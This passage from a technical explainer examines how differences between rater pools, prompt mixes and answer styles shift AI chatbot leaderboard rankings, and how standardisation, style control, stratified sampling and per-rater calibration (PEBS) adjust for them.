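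Raters also decide whether to take part. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, lists self-selection, the user population and the mix of prompts as influences on the site's leaderboard. This self-selection biases the comparison only if the kinds of people who visit the site change while models join and leave it.

### A test for adjusters

Developers could adjust for dozens of rater characteristics. A characteristic is a good candidate if it meets three conditions:

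- It affects ratings. For absolute ratings, an effect on leniency is enough. For pairwise data, the characteristic must affect which answer people prefer or how firmly they prefer it.
- It differs between the pools, or between the raters of one model and the raters of another.
- It is not a result of the answers or models under comparison.

The first two conditions resemble those in Groenewegen's test for hospital adjusters. The third prevents the developer from removing a real difference between models. Suppose 80% of A's users finish their task and 60% of B's do. With either model, 90% of users who finish approve of the answers, and 40% of those who give up do. A's approval rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%, and B's is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%. Standardising to an equal share of finished tasks would make the scores identical, even though A is ahead because it helps more people finish.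 Adjusting for answer length raises a similar problem, because length is part of what the model produced.

Age meets the third condition because a system's answers can't change it. There is also some evidence that age affects preferences. Petrova and colleagues found that a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Older participants also declared ties more often (12.5%, compared with 9.7% for the youngest group), which makes their preferences look weaker.

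Two features of the study make the effect of age hard to interpret. Many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores, so a small change in preference could move a model several places. Participants also chose their own topics, so older and younger people may have preferred different models because they asked about different things. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which tests models on marketing ideas, found no significant reordering by age or gender. That result does not rule out an effect of age elsewhere, because the gap between the best and worst models was small, usually under 0.3 Bradley–Terry points (a win rate of at most 57%). Age is worth recording, but a developer should check its effect on the prompts and models in question before adjusting for it.

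Language can change which model wins. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided LMArena votes into four groups by prompt language. They used a voting method that chooses a model, or a random draw among several, that no rival would be expected to beat. With all the votes pooled, the method chose Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. When they instead looked for the choice with the best result in its worst language group, they got a random draw among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4.

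They also give a hypothetical example of how much the winner can depend on the mix of English and Spanish speakers. Among English speakers, model 1 beats models 2 and 3, and model 2 beats model 3, each with 80% of the votes. Spanish speakers vote the same way, except that 80% of them prefer model 3 to model 1. If English speakers cast 51% of the votes, model 1 beats both other models, with 50.6% of the votes against model 3. If their share falls to 49%, model 1 gets 49.4% against model 3, and each model loses to one of the others.

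The language of a prompt is part of the task as well as a characteristic of the rater, so low ratings on Spanish prompts may reflect the model's poor Spanish. Standardising to the target population's mix of languages keeps that weakness in the score, weighted by Spanish's share of the mix. Raising the model's Spanish ratings to match its English ones would hide it. The third condition can also fail in product data, because bilingual users may switch to English after getting poor answers in Spanish. A developer can avoid this by using the language that people reported before they tried any model.

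### Whether to remove differences in expertise

Expertise passes the test in many comparisons, but people disagree about whether to adjust for it. Some would treat it like age. If most of a product's users are not experts, a pool of specialists gives too much weight to things that ordinary users don't notice or need, so the developer should adjust the result towards the users. Others argue that experts are better at measuring the same thing. They spot errors that other people miss, and users would presumably also prefer the correct answer if they knew which one it was. Adjusting towards the users would then put the users' mistakes back into the score.

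The slope in Liu and colleagues' formula reflects the second view, in which an expert's choices follow quality more closely. The formula assumes that all raters are trying to judge the same quality, and its basic form has one slope per rater for all subjects. Liu and colleagues note that a person may be reliable on some types of prompt and much less so on others. For example, a professional translator has no special authority on tax law.

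Whether to rely on experts or laypeople depends on what the raters are judging. An expert can better judge whether a legal answer is correct, and laypeople's votes are a poor substitute, even in larger numbers. Whether the answer's tone is pleasant is a matter of taste, so the natural standard is the target population's average, and an expert's opinion counts no more than anyone else's. A single question about which answer is better overall mixes the two judgements. Asking experts about accuracy and users about everything else would keep them separate, but someone would still have to decide how much each counts.

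Pools of experts may also differ from other pools in effort. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of machine translation, used 35 professional translators and 82 other assessors. Both groups received the same training materials, but only the translators had to pass a selection test. The translators spent a median of 14 minutes on each segment of text, while the assessors spent 5. A difference between their judgements could come from knowledge, selection or time. If time is the cause, a developer could get closer to expert judgements by paying assessors to spend longer on each segment.

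### Fatigue and inattention

A tired rater is likely to have a lower slope and more noise, which would pull pairwise results towards 50%. Contractors who judge answers for hours may be more prone to this than users who rate one answer in passing. There is little direct evidence on fatigue, and most of the related evidence is about inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues studied pairs of ratings that the same annotator had given to similar answers to similar prompts in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial subjects. In 20% of these pairs, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The researchers doubt that inattention explains all of this, because annotators who passed attention checks were also inconsistent.

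Noise of this kind does not always average out. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, the more inconsistent half of the annotators rated harm 13 points lower on average than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of this pattern, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, while someone who answers at random will average about 50. Either way, a pool with more erratic raters can have a different average as well as a less precise one.

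Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained little or none of their inconsistency, so age and politics can't be used as a substitute for measuring it. A developer who wants to adjust for fatigue would need a more direct measure, such as how many answers a rater has already judged that day. This measure meets the third condition if the answers are shown in random order. The time a rater spends on an answer fails that condition because long or confusing answers take more time to read.

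### Two pools judging the same answers

To learn whether two pools prefer different answers, a developer needs both pools to judge the same answers. Few public datasets allow this. Jha could not use PRISM, because only one person rated each conversation, or HelpSteer2, because it contains combined scores without identifying the raters. His study uses MultiPref and human votes from MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots.

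| | MultiPref | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Pools | Screened experts and crowdworkers | The benchmark's creators and recruited experts |
| Comparisons on which each pool was unanimous | 2,885 | 246 |
| Pools gave different verdicts | 23.6% | 30.5% |
| Pools chose opposite winners | 9.2% | 8.5% |
| Models that changed place, out of six | 0 | 0 |

The first row of percentages includes the cases in the second row and also those where one pool chose a winner and the other declared a tie.

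The result depends heavily on the restriction to unanimous comparisons. MultiPref's two experts disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time, often leaving no majority, and Jha's main analysis keeps only 27.6% of the comparisons. He regards the 9.2% share with opposite winners as a minimum, because these comparisons are probably the easier ones. When he used all the comparisons, the share ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how he settled split votes. The 2.5% comes from counting every split as a tie, which increases the total but adds no reversals.

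Some of those reversals would occur even if the pools had identical preferences. Suppose every rater in both pools has an 80% chance of choosing the better of two answers. Leaving ties aside, the chance that two unanimous pairs of raters choose opposite winners is:

2 × 0.8² × 0.2² / (0.8² + 0.2²)² = 11%

This is more than the 9.2% that Jha observed. His figure shows that the verdict on a single comparison depends heavily on who judged it, but it doesn't show how much of that comes from the difference between experts and crowdworkers, because another pair of crowdworkers might have reversed just as many verdicts.

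The models' win rates shifted by up to 2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. These shifts are better evidence of a difference between the pools, because each win rate averages over about 3,500 comparisons. If the judgements were independent, chance alone would produce shifts of roughly 1 point, so at least part of the shift is probably real.

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, provide the missing comparison within each pool. They split MultiPref's expert judgements and its crowdworker judgements into two sets each. An AI model recorded which answer in each pair was longer, more formal and so on. For each trait, the researchers calculated a strength between −1 and 1. This is the agreement between raters' choices and the trait, beyond chance, multiplied by the share of pairs in which one answer showed the trait more.

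| Trait | Experts (two sets) | Crowdworkers (two sets) | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |
| More concise | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 |
| More bold and italics | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |

The two sets from the same pool never differed by more than 0.02, while experts and crowdworkers differed by at least 0.05 on verbosity. The pools therefore differ in the strength of their preferences but not in the direction. Findeis and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers rely more on simple rules of thumb, such as choosing the longer answer. Noisier judgements from the experts could also explain the difference, because noise would weaken all the preferences by a similar proportion, and the experts' average strengths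 are between 84% and 94% of the crowdworkers' on all five traits.

Either explanation helps account for Jha's unchanged rankings, since a weaker version of the same preferences tends to shrink the gaps between models without reordering them. His ranking stayed the same under four of the five rules he tried for handling split votes. The fifth changed the rank of four of the six models, which he attributes to an imbalance in the dataset: raters chose the second answer much more often than the first.

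The unchanged ranking also depended on luck. Two of the models were 0.8 percentage points apart, and Jha puts the chance that they would swap places at 38%. He estimates a 28% chance that at least one of the six models would move, compared with 86% in a ranking of ten. He got almost the same figure for six models by repeatedly resampling the comparisons, which supports the arithmetic. However, the estimate includes sampling error as well as the effect of the pools, so more comparisons would probably lower it.

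AI judges, which many developers use in place of people, resemble the crowdworkers more than the experts in both studies. Jha tested two of Alibaba's Qwen models and one of Google's Gemma models. On comparisons where the judge's verdict didn't depend on the order of the answers, the three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. In the other study, GPT-4 Turbo responded to every trait in the table at least as strongly as the crowdworkers did. A developer who tests a judge against crowdworkers may therefore overestimate how well it would match experts.

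### Comparing raters across datasets

Comparisons between datasets often show much larger differences, but datasets differ in more than their raters. Findeis and colleagues found that people in both PRISM and Chatbot Arena preferred longer and more confident answers, while those in PRISM also favoured polite language and disliked casual language. PRISM's annotators had mostly discussed controversial subjects, and anyone might want a more polite answer on those.

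In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) compared seven datasets without deciding in advance which traits to look for. They converted each answer in a pair into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted one list from the other, and trained a small neural network to describe the differences using 32 features. A language model then put each feature into words. They used a regression to estimate how much each feature raised or lowered an answer's chance of being preferred, holding the difference in length constant.

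Some preferences reversed between datasets. On Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, a set of annotator judgements that Anthropic collected, engaging with violent or illegal requests lowered an answer's chance by 14 points. Jokes made an answer more likely to win among Reddit and Chatbot Arena users but less likely in HH-RLHF.

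As Movva and colleagues' description of the data shows, a preference dataset combines prompts, pairs of answers to those prompts, and people's choices between the answers. All three can differ between datasets, but only the choices depend directly on the raters' preferences. The datasets' differing results for jokes and refusals therefore don't show that volunteers like jokes and dislike refusals while paid annotators feel the opposite.

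Raters can only express preferences about things that vary between the answers they see, so comparing preferences across datasets can mislead. Annotators for two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, got the same instruction to hold conversations about values. PRISM's answers came independently from 21 models, so they differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model refused. Community Alignment's answers differed more in content because they came from one model prompted for four answers with diverse values.

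In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. The researchers read the conversations and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt. Hostility to environmentalism seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically left or centre. An adjustment that treated the 34-point drop as a characteristic of the raters would wrongly apply it to prompts where sustainability matters.

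Within Community Alignment, most annotators strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. Individuals varied more on this preference than on any other, and it is a clear case of a rater–answer interaction. If one pool had many more people who prefer paragraphs than another, models that write in paragraphs would do better in that pool.

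Movva and colleagues tested how a change in one preference affects a ranking by reversing Chatbot Arena votes in which visitors had favoured a harmful answer over a refusal, leaving the prompts and answers unchanged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 Elo points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. Of the 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points, enough to turn an even match into a 57% chance of winning. Deliberately reversing votes is a much stronger change than replacing one ordinary pool with another. The reversal had such a wide effect because some models refuse far more often than others, so a preference about refusals consistently helps or harms the same models. If pools disagreed about something all the models do equally often, the ranking would barely change, however strong the disagreement.

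## Adjusting for the mix of prompts and for the style of answers

Rater pools often differ in what they ask about as well as in what they like. If one pool asks mostly programming questions and another mostly asks for help with writing, their votes can rank the same models differently even if every rater has the same taste. Standardisation can correct for the mix of prompts. The length and formatting of answers also affect votes, but correcting for them is more disputed.

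### Standardising over prompt categories

To standardise over prompts, an analyst sorts them into categories and estimates how often one model beats the other in each. The overall result is the average of these win rates, weighted by each category's share of the target population.

Suppose model X beats model Y on 65% of coding prompts and 45% of all other prompts. Coding made up 12.4% of prompts on Showdown, a public leaderboard run by Scale AI, according to the company's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025). Scale AI sells human ratings to AI developers. The table compares Showdown's mix with that of a product where coding makes up 40% of prompts.

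| Coding's share of prompts | Calculation | X's overall win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12.4% | 0.124 × 65 + 0.876 × 45 | 47.5% |
| 40% | 0.4 × 65 + 0.6 × 45 | 53% |

Y wins with Showdown's mix of prompts and X wins with the product's mix, although X's win rate in each category is the same in both. The winner changes when coding reaches 25% of prompts.

Adjusting for a prompt's category is usually sound because people write their prompts before they see the answers. Follow-up prompts are an exception. A user whose program still doesn't work will ask about it again, so a model that gives poor answers can increase the share of coding prompts. Classifying each conversation by its opening prompt avoids this problem.

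With more than two models, the analyst can fit a separate Bradley–Terry model in each category, but should then average the win rates, not the scores. Suppose X leads Y by 4 points on 30% of prompts and trails by 1.5 points on the other 70%. A 4-point lead means winning 98% of votes and a 1.5-point deficit means winning 18%, so X would win 0.3 × 98 + 0.7 × 18 = 42% of votes overall. Averaging the scores would instead put X slightly ahead, by 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1.5 = 0.15 points, because it counts the full 4-point lead even though a smaller lead would have won nearly as many votes.

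### Who chooses the target shares

A company that wants a model for its own staff can take the target shares from a log of the prompts they send. It still has to decide whether to count prompts or people, because if a few programmers send most of the prompts, coding's share of prompts will be much larger than programmers' share of the staff.

A leaderboard that pools all its votes uses whatever mix of prompts its visitors bring, and this mix can be manipulated. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) found that adding prompts on which a model does well could raise it by as many as 15 places, even when the added prompts were limited to about 10% of all comparisons. Reka Core, for example, rose from 33rd to 18th with extra prompts in Hungarian. Whoever sets the target shares has similar power over the ranking, which is a good reason to set them before looking at the results. Publishing the win rate in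 each category also lets readers apply their own shares.

Arena largely leaves the choice to its readers. According to its help page, its leaderboards open on an "Overall" ranking, and a menu offers rankings for particular kinds of prompt. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena added eight occupational categories in November 2025, including law and government, medicine and healthcare, and software, along with an Expert category that contains 5.5% of prompts. The help page describes the Expert prompts as written by expert contributors, but according to the changelog, Arena selects them from ordinary visitors' prompts for their specificity and the depth of reasoning they require. The Expert ranking therefore reflects difficult prompts, and the people judging the answers need not be experts.

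In June 2026, Arena also divided its web-development rankings into categories after analysing more than 250,000 prompts. It said that a single combined ranking hid important differences between models.

The Overall ranking has no fixed target population. Arena keeps only a limited number of copies of very common prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. Common requests therefore count for less than their share of visitors' prompts. In May 2026, Arena also began to count votes from people who had been chatting with one model when the site asked them to compare two. These votes involve longer and harder prompts, and more coding. Arena found that they were biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. It added a term to the Bradley–Terry model for each bias, but the changelog mentions no correction for the change in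 the prompt mix. A model that is good at coding could therefore have gained points in the Overall ranking without improving.

### Classification errors and small categories

Leaderboards use software to sort prompts because there are too many to sort by hand. Scale AI had a language model assign each prompt to one of 14 categories. Many prompts fit more than one category. For example, a request to summarise a program's error report could count as summarisation or coding.

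These errors weaken the adjustment. Suppose 12.4% of the prompts are about coding, and the software recognises 80% of them but also labels 5% of the other prompts as coding. Only 69% of the prompts it labels as coding are about coding, so X's win rate among them is 58.9% instead of 65%. Among the remaining prompts, it is 45.6%. Standardising to 40% coding gives 0.4 × 58.9 + 0.6 × 45.6 = 50.9%, but the correct answer is 53%. The adjustment raises X's score from 47.5%, but by only about 60% of the amount it should. An analyst can estimate the error rates by having people classify a random sample of prompts.

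Changes in the classification rules can also make old and new rankings hard to compare. In October 2025, Arena changed its Coding category to exclude prompts that only looked like code, such as text with formatting symbols. It also applied the new rule to past votes, which kept the category consistent over time.

Standardising can also make a win rate less precise when it gives more weight to a category with few votes. If X and Y have been compared 1,000 times and 124 of those comparisons were about coding, the 95% margin of error on X's coding win rate is 8.4 percentage points. Standardising to a mix with 40% coding prompts more than triples the weight on that rate. X's standardised win rate is then 53% with a margin of error of 3.9 points, which is not enough to establish that X is ahead.

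In the preprint *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) calculated ranges for models' ranks from about 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes, letting each model's score vary with features of the prompt, such as its length. For five models that included GPT-4 and the much weaker Vicuna-7B, the estimated order changed as prompts got longer. The ranges also widened, until the votes no longer supported any order among several of the models. A model that falls from second to fourth in a small category may therefore not be any worse there, which is a reason not to read too much into category rankings.

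### Predicting a ranking for each prompt

Ranking models on a narrow category of prompts requires a very large number of votes overall. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the example of SQL, a language for querying databases, which accounts for only 0.6% of prompts on Chatbot Arena. They estimate that a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so the site would have to collect around a million votes in total.

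Members of the Chatbot Arena team developed an alternative that predicts the ranking from the text of the prompt. They adapted a language model much as developers do to build a reward model, except that it takes only the prompt as input and outputs a Bradley–Terry score for each of 130 AI models. They trained it on up to 1.5 million votes so that its scores for each prompt predicted which answer the visitor had chosen. Because it learns from similar prompts, it can produce a ranking for a prompt whose answers nobody has judged.

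To rank models for a target population, the analyst runs the system on a sample of that population's prompts, averages the predicted win rates for each pair of models, and finds the Bradley–Terry scores that best match those averages. This is standardisation with each prompt as its own category, and nobody has to rate answers to the sampled prompts. Frick and colleagues found that 100 to 250 mathematics or Chinese-language prompts were enough to produce a ranking close to the one based on actual votes. Both categories were large, so the result is weaker evidence about rare subjects such as SQL.

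The new system predicts people's choices considerably better than a single ranking does. On 41,507 votes held out of training, the ordinary leaderboard did somewhat better than a coin toss, and the best version of the new system improved on the leaderboard by several times as much. In January 2025, the researchers also entered the system on Chatbot Arena as if it were a model, sending each prompt to whichever of 34 models it ranked highest for that prompt. The best version scored 1,389, while the strongest single model it could choose scored 1,364. A 25-point lead corresponds to winning about 54% of votes, a modest gain that came entirely from matching models to prompts.

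The system also worked on LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions whose answers a computer can check. Using it to choose a model for each question gave a higher overall score than using any one of the available models for all of them. The predicted rankings therefore reflect some real differences in ability as well as visitors' tastes.

The main limitation for a company using this method is that it predicts how Chatbot Arena's visitors would vote on the company's prompts. If the company's users have different tastes, the ranking could still be wrong for them.

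### How style control works

In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction for style on Chatbot Arena, which LMSYS, a research group, ran at the time. The method adds differences in style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + …)))

Each d is a difference between the two answers, such as how much longer A's is, and each c is a coefficient for the effect of that difference on the vote. A computer estimates the coefficients together with the models' scores. If longer answers tend to win, the coefficient for length is positive, and models that write long answers get lower scores than they would without the correction.

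LMSYS measured length in tokens, the words and pieces of words that language models process. It divided the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers, because 20 extra tokens matter more in a short answer. The result is 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500. LMSYS did the same for the number of lists, headers and bold passages, and put all the differences on a common scale. It then estimated the coefficients for these three formatting features with and without length in the formula.

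| Style feature | Coefficient with length included | Coefficient without length |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 |

Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, and its answers are always one unit longer than B's on the common scale but otherwise have the same style. Without style control, A's lead is 0.41 points. Subtracting the coefficient for length leaves 0.16 points, or a 54% win rate.

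The correction lowered Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and it raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. ChatGPT-4o stayed in first place.

In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji and tone to the formula in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, using a language model to classify each answer's tone. Length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238, while the coefficient for a very positive tone was 0.029. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7, which has a plainer style, rose.

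Arena now publishes its text, image-understanding, search and document rankings both with and without style control, according to Arena's description of its public data.

### Style control on Showdown

Showdown collects its votes during conversations in Scale AI's chat application. The application occasionally offers users a comparison between the model they are using and another, without naming either. Users can decline before seeing the answers. If they accept, they choose the left answer, the right answer, "both good" or "both bad". Scale AI's formula includes terms for any advantage to the model already in use and for differences in length, formatting and loading time.

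In September 2025, Scale AI reported that an answer 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 English words) shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. The two figures don't add up to 100%, presumably because of ties. They reflect both length and any difference in quality between models that write long answers and models that write short ones, which is why the regression estimates a separate score for each model.

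The following table gives the ranks of four models before and after the correction.

| Model | No style control | Loading time only | Length only | Formatting only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Google's two Gemini models wrote the longest answers on average, and controlling for length lowered their ranks. Showdown ranks a model by how many others are ahead of it by more than the margins of error, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's fourth place means that three models were clearly ahead, although six had higher estimated scores.

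### Whether style control removes quality

An answer's style comes from the model being compared, so style fails the third condition of the test for adjusters. An answer may be longer because it includes an example or a warning that the reader needs, and raters who prefer it for that reason are not making a mistake.

Adjusting for length can penalize useful content, and the way the regression estimates the coefficients makes this hard to avoid. Each model's score already accounts for its overall success, so the length coefficient comes mainly from comparing prompts on which a model's answer was longer than its rival's with prompts on which it was shorter. If models' answers are longer when they contain more useful content, the coefficient includes the value of that content. The correction then deducts this value from every model that writes long answers. LMSYS acknowledges the problem and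 gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better.

The coefficient for lists, for example, falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when the formula includes length, so most of the apparent effect of lists came from the greater length of the answers that contained them. The formula leaves out correctness, so the coefficient for length may similarly include some of the effect of correctness.

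Loading time is an even clearer case. Showdown's users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, so the correction lowers the scores of slow models. Scale AI suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but says an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern. One such factor may be reasoning. Versions of Claude that reason at length before answering are slower, and in Scale AI's results they beat the standard versions on difficult prompts. If they also take longest on those prompts, the coefficient for loading time will include some of the benefit of reasoning. Controlling for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second to seventh, and some of that fall may be a penalty for better answers.

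Sometimes the user asks for a particular style. Chen and colleagues found that very negative answers beat neutral ones in 54% of comparisons and beat moderately negative ones in 65%. They attribute this to requests such as "Roast me", for which an insulting tone is part of a good answer.

LMSYS defends style control as a way to see the effects of style and content separately, without requiring anyone to ignore style. Arena publishes both the corrected and uncorrected rankings, which fits this defence, because a reader who values long, well-formatted answers can use the uncorrected one.

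Another reason to correct for style is that users can often change it with an instruction such as "answer in one paragraph", so a company that plans to do this has reason to discount a model's usual style. Some raters may also use length as a shortcut for judging quality, as MultiPref's crowdworkers may have done, and developers can exploit this. LMArena stated that Meta had customised the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick "to optimize for human preference", according to Willison (2025), a software developer's blog. Style control reduces what developers gain from this strategy, at least for the features in the formula.

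Adjusting for style is easiest to defend when the difference in style comes from how the leaderboard runs the models. On Showdown, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often returned answers without the symbols that the application turns into headings and lists. Scale AI did not instruct the models to use formatting and showed their answers unchanged. With that instruction, the answers would probably have looked better. Controlling for formatting alone raised o3 from ninth to fifth, and that correction seems fair.

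The case for controlling length is weaker, because making an answer much shorter usually means leaving something out. Yet length accounts for most of the correction on both leaderboards. A style-controlled score therefore estimates how a model would do if its answers were as long and as heavily formatted as its rivals' but otherwise unchanged, and it can't be read as a measure of substance.

Researchers could test that assumption by writing a long and a short version of the same answer, checking that both contain the same information, and randomly choosing which one each rater sees. LMSYS planned randomised trials in 2024, but the later work on tone again used ordinary votes. Chen and colleagues give the same warning about unmeasured causes.

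Style may also matter more for some prompts than for others, just as patients' characteristics mattered more for some kinds of care. In August 2025, Arena found that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes in ordinary chat. It made the ranking without style correction the default for search while it studied the difference. The same problem can arise within the text ranking, which uses the same length coefficient whether a prompt asks for a one-word fact or an essay.

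### Fixing the mix before anyone rates

A developer that pays for ratings can choose the prompts in advance. In stratified sampling, it divides the available prompts into groups and takes a set number from each. In the example of X and Y, it could collect 400 comparisons on coding prompts and 600 on others. X's expected win rate would then be 53% without any reweighting, with a margin of error of 3.0 points. Reweighting 1,000 comparisons from Showdown's mix gives a margin of 3.9 points, and it would take about 1,650 comparisons to bring that down to 3.0.

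Meta used this approach to improve the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how the company selected conversations for paid annotators to judge. It first removed conversations that raised privacy or safety concerns. It then discarded prompts that were very similar in meaning to others. Finally, it used stratified sampling to match either the original mix of conversations or a mix that it had set in advance. The constraints included the following:

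- At least 10% of the sample had to be the first exchange in a conversation, because first impressions matter to users.
- No character could account for more than 3% of the conversations, however popular it was.

Meta also monitored the mix of languages and regions, the user's purpose, the length of the conversation, and the quality and difficulty of the prompt.

Both listed constraints can move the sample away from what users actually do. If one character accounted for 15% of conversations, the cap would cut its share to 3%. This makes sense for training, where Meta wanted the model to learn from many characters. To estimate how satisfied the average user is, however, an analyst would have to weight that character's ratings five times as heavily as ratings from conversations whose share the sampling left unchanged. Removing similar prompts also makes common requests underrepresented, since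 they lose more copies than unusual ones. Stratified sampling restores the original mix only for the characteristics that Meta used to define its groups.

Meta applied a form of style control at this stage too, filtering pairs of answers by their differences in length and number of emoji so that the reward model would not learn to rely on these features. Nie and colleagues accept that length may be related to quality but argue that it should not be the main reason for a preference. Filtering avoids estimating a coefficient for length, but it also discards evidence. If a good answer to a prompt needs to be much longer than a poor one, a strict filter would remove the pair, and the reward model would not learn from the annotators' preference for the better answer.

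## Modelling each rater separately

The adjustments for prompts and style assume that everyone judges answers in the same way. A developer can instead model each rater separately, to correct for how the rater uses the scale, to learn which answers the rater prefers, or both. Correcting for scale use means estimating the rater's leniency and slope.

### Correcting how a rater uses the scale

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies a long-established statistical technique to ratings of AI answers. The name stands for "per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage". The study is a workshop paper by a single researcher at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi. It assumes that each rating has this form:

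rating = slope × reward score + offset + noise

The reward score comes from a reward model that all raters share. It takes the place of quality in the earlier formula for a rating, and the offset is the rater's leniency. The method has four steps:

1. Train one reward model on everyone's pairwise choices and use it to score the answers.
2. For each rater, fit a straight line relating their ratings to the reward scores. This gives a first estimate of the rater's slope and offset.
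3. Estimate how much raters really differ. The estimated offsets vary partly because people differ and partly because each estimate rests on few ratings. Subtracting the average sampling variance from the observed variance leaves t², the variance between raters.
4. Pull each rater's offset towards the average offset, and do the same for the slopes.

The last step is called partial pooling, and it uses a weight w:

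corrected offset = w × rater's own offset + (1 − w) × average offset, where w = t² / (t² + V)

V is the sampling variance of that rater's estimate. If a rater has given many ratings, V is small and w is close to 1, so the rater keeps nearly all of their own offset. If the rater has given few, w is close to 0 and the rater gets an offset close to the average.

Suppose a rater appears to mark 20 points above average, with a sampling variance V of 100. Across all raters, the estimated offsets have a variance of 250, of which 100 is sampling error, so the variance of the true offsets, t², is 150. The weight is 150 / (150 + 100) = 0.6. If the average offset is 0, the corrected offset is 0.6 × 20 = +12. With four times as many ratings, V would fall to 25, the weight would rise to 0.86 and the corrected offset would be +17.

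Raj uses the line to predict ratings, but a developer could reverse it to put different people's marks on a common scale. If the rater in the example has an average slope and gives an answer 80, the equivalent mark from an average rater is 68. Trusting the first estimate completely would give 60.

### How well the correction works

Raj's main test uses PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries held 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers from 0 to 100. Each participant has a permanent identifier, so researchers can link all of one person's ratings. Raj kept the 1,394 participants with at least six usable ratings. He fitted the lines on four-fifths of each person's ratings and predicted the rest, repeating this until he had predicted every rating once.

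| Method | Typical error, in points out of 100 | Compared with one common line |
|---|---|---|
| Reward scores without calibration | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One common slope and offset | 25.52 | – |
| Separate line for each rater, no pooling | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| PEBS | 23.33 | −8.58% |

Most of the improvement comes from giving each rater a separate line, and partial pooling adds a further 1.6 percentage points. Correcting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, compared with 0.74% for correcting only the slopes. The method therefore helps mainly by correcting for leniency, which is unnecessary for pairwise comparisons. The remaining error of 23 points is large.

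The gain shrank in harder tests, to 7.55% when Raj predicted people's later ratings from their earlier ones and to 5.88% when he withheld whole conversations. On the withheld conversations, a competing method called P-GenRM, which learns a set of typical raters, reduced the error by 8.13%.

PEBS also reduced the error by 9.66% on the harm ratings in PluriHarms. On MultiPref it reduced the error by only 0.47%, although Raj's formula had predicted a reduction of about 18%. MultiPref's annotators chose from five degrees of preference instead of marking on a long scale, and the formula's assumptions do not fit such data.

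Raj reports that PEBS failed on two of the three models he groups as the Llama family, but his test did not use individual people's ratings. He used HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify its annotators, and treated its marks for five qualities, such as coherence and verbosity, as if they came from five raters. After he trained the reward models on coherence alone, applying PEBS increased the error on coherence by 171% with Llama-3-8B and by 110% with Yi-1.5-34B. With Mistral-Small-22B, the error fell by 20%, but the result was too uncertain to count as a gain. When he trained the same three models on verbosity instead, the error on coherence fell by 42% to 43%.

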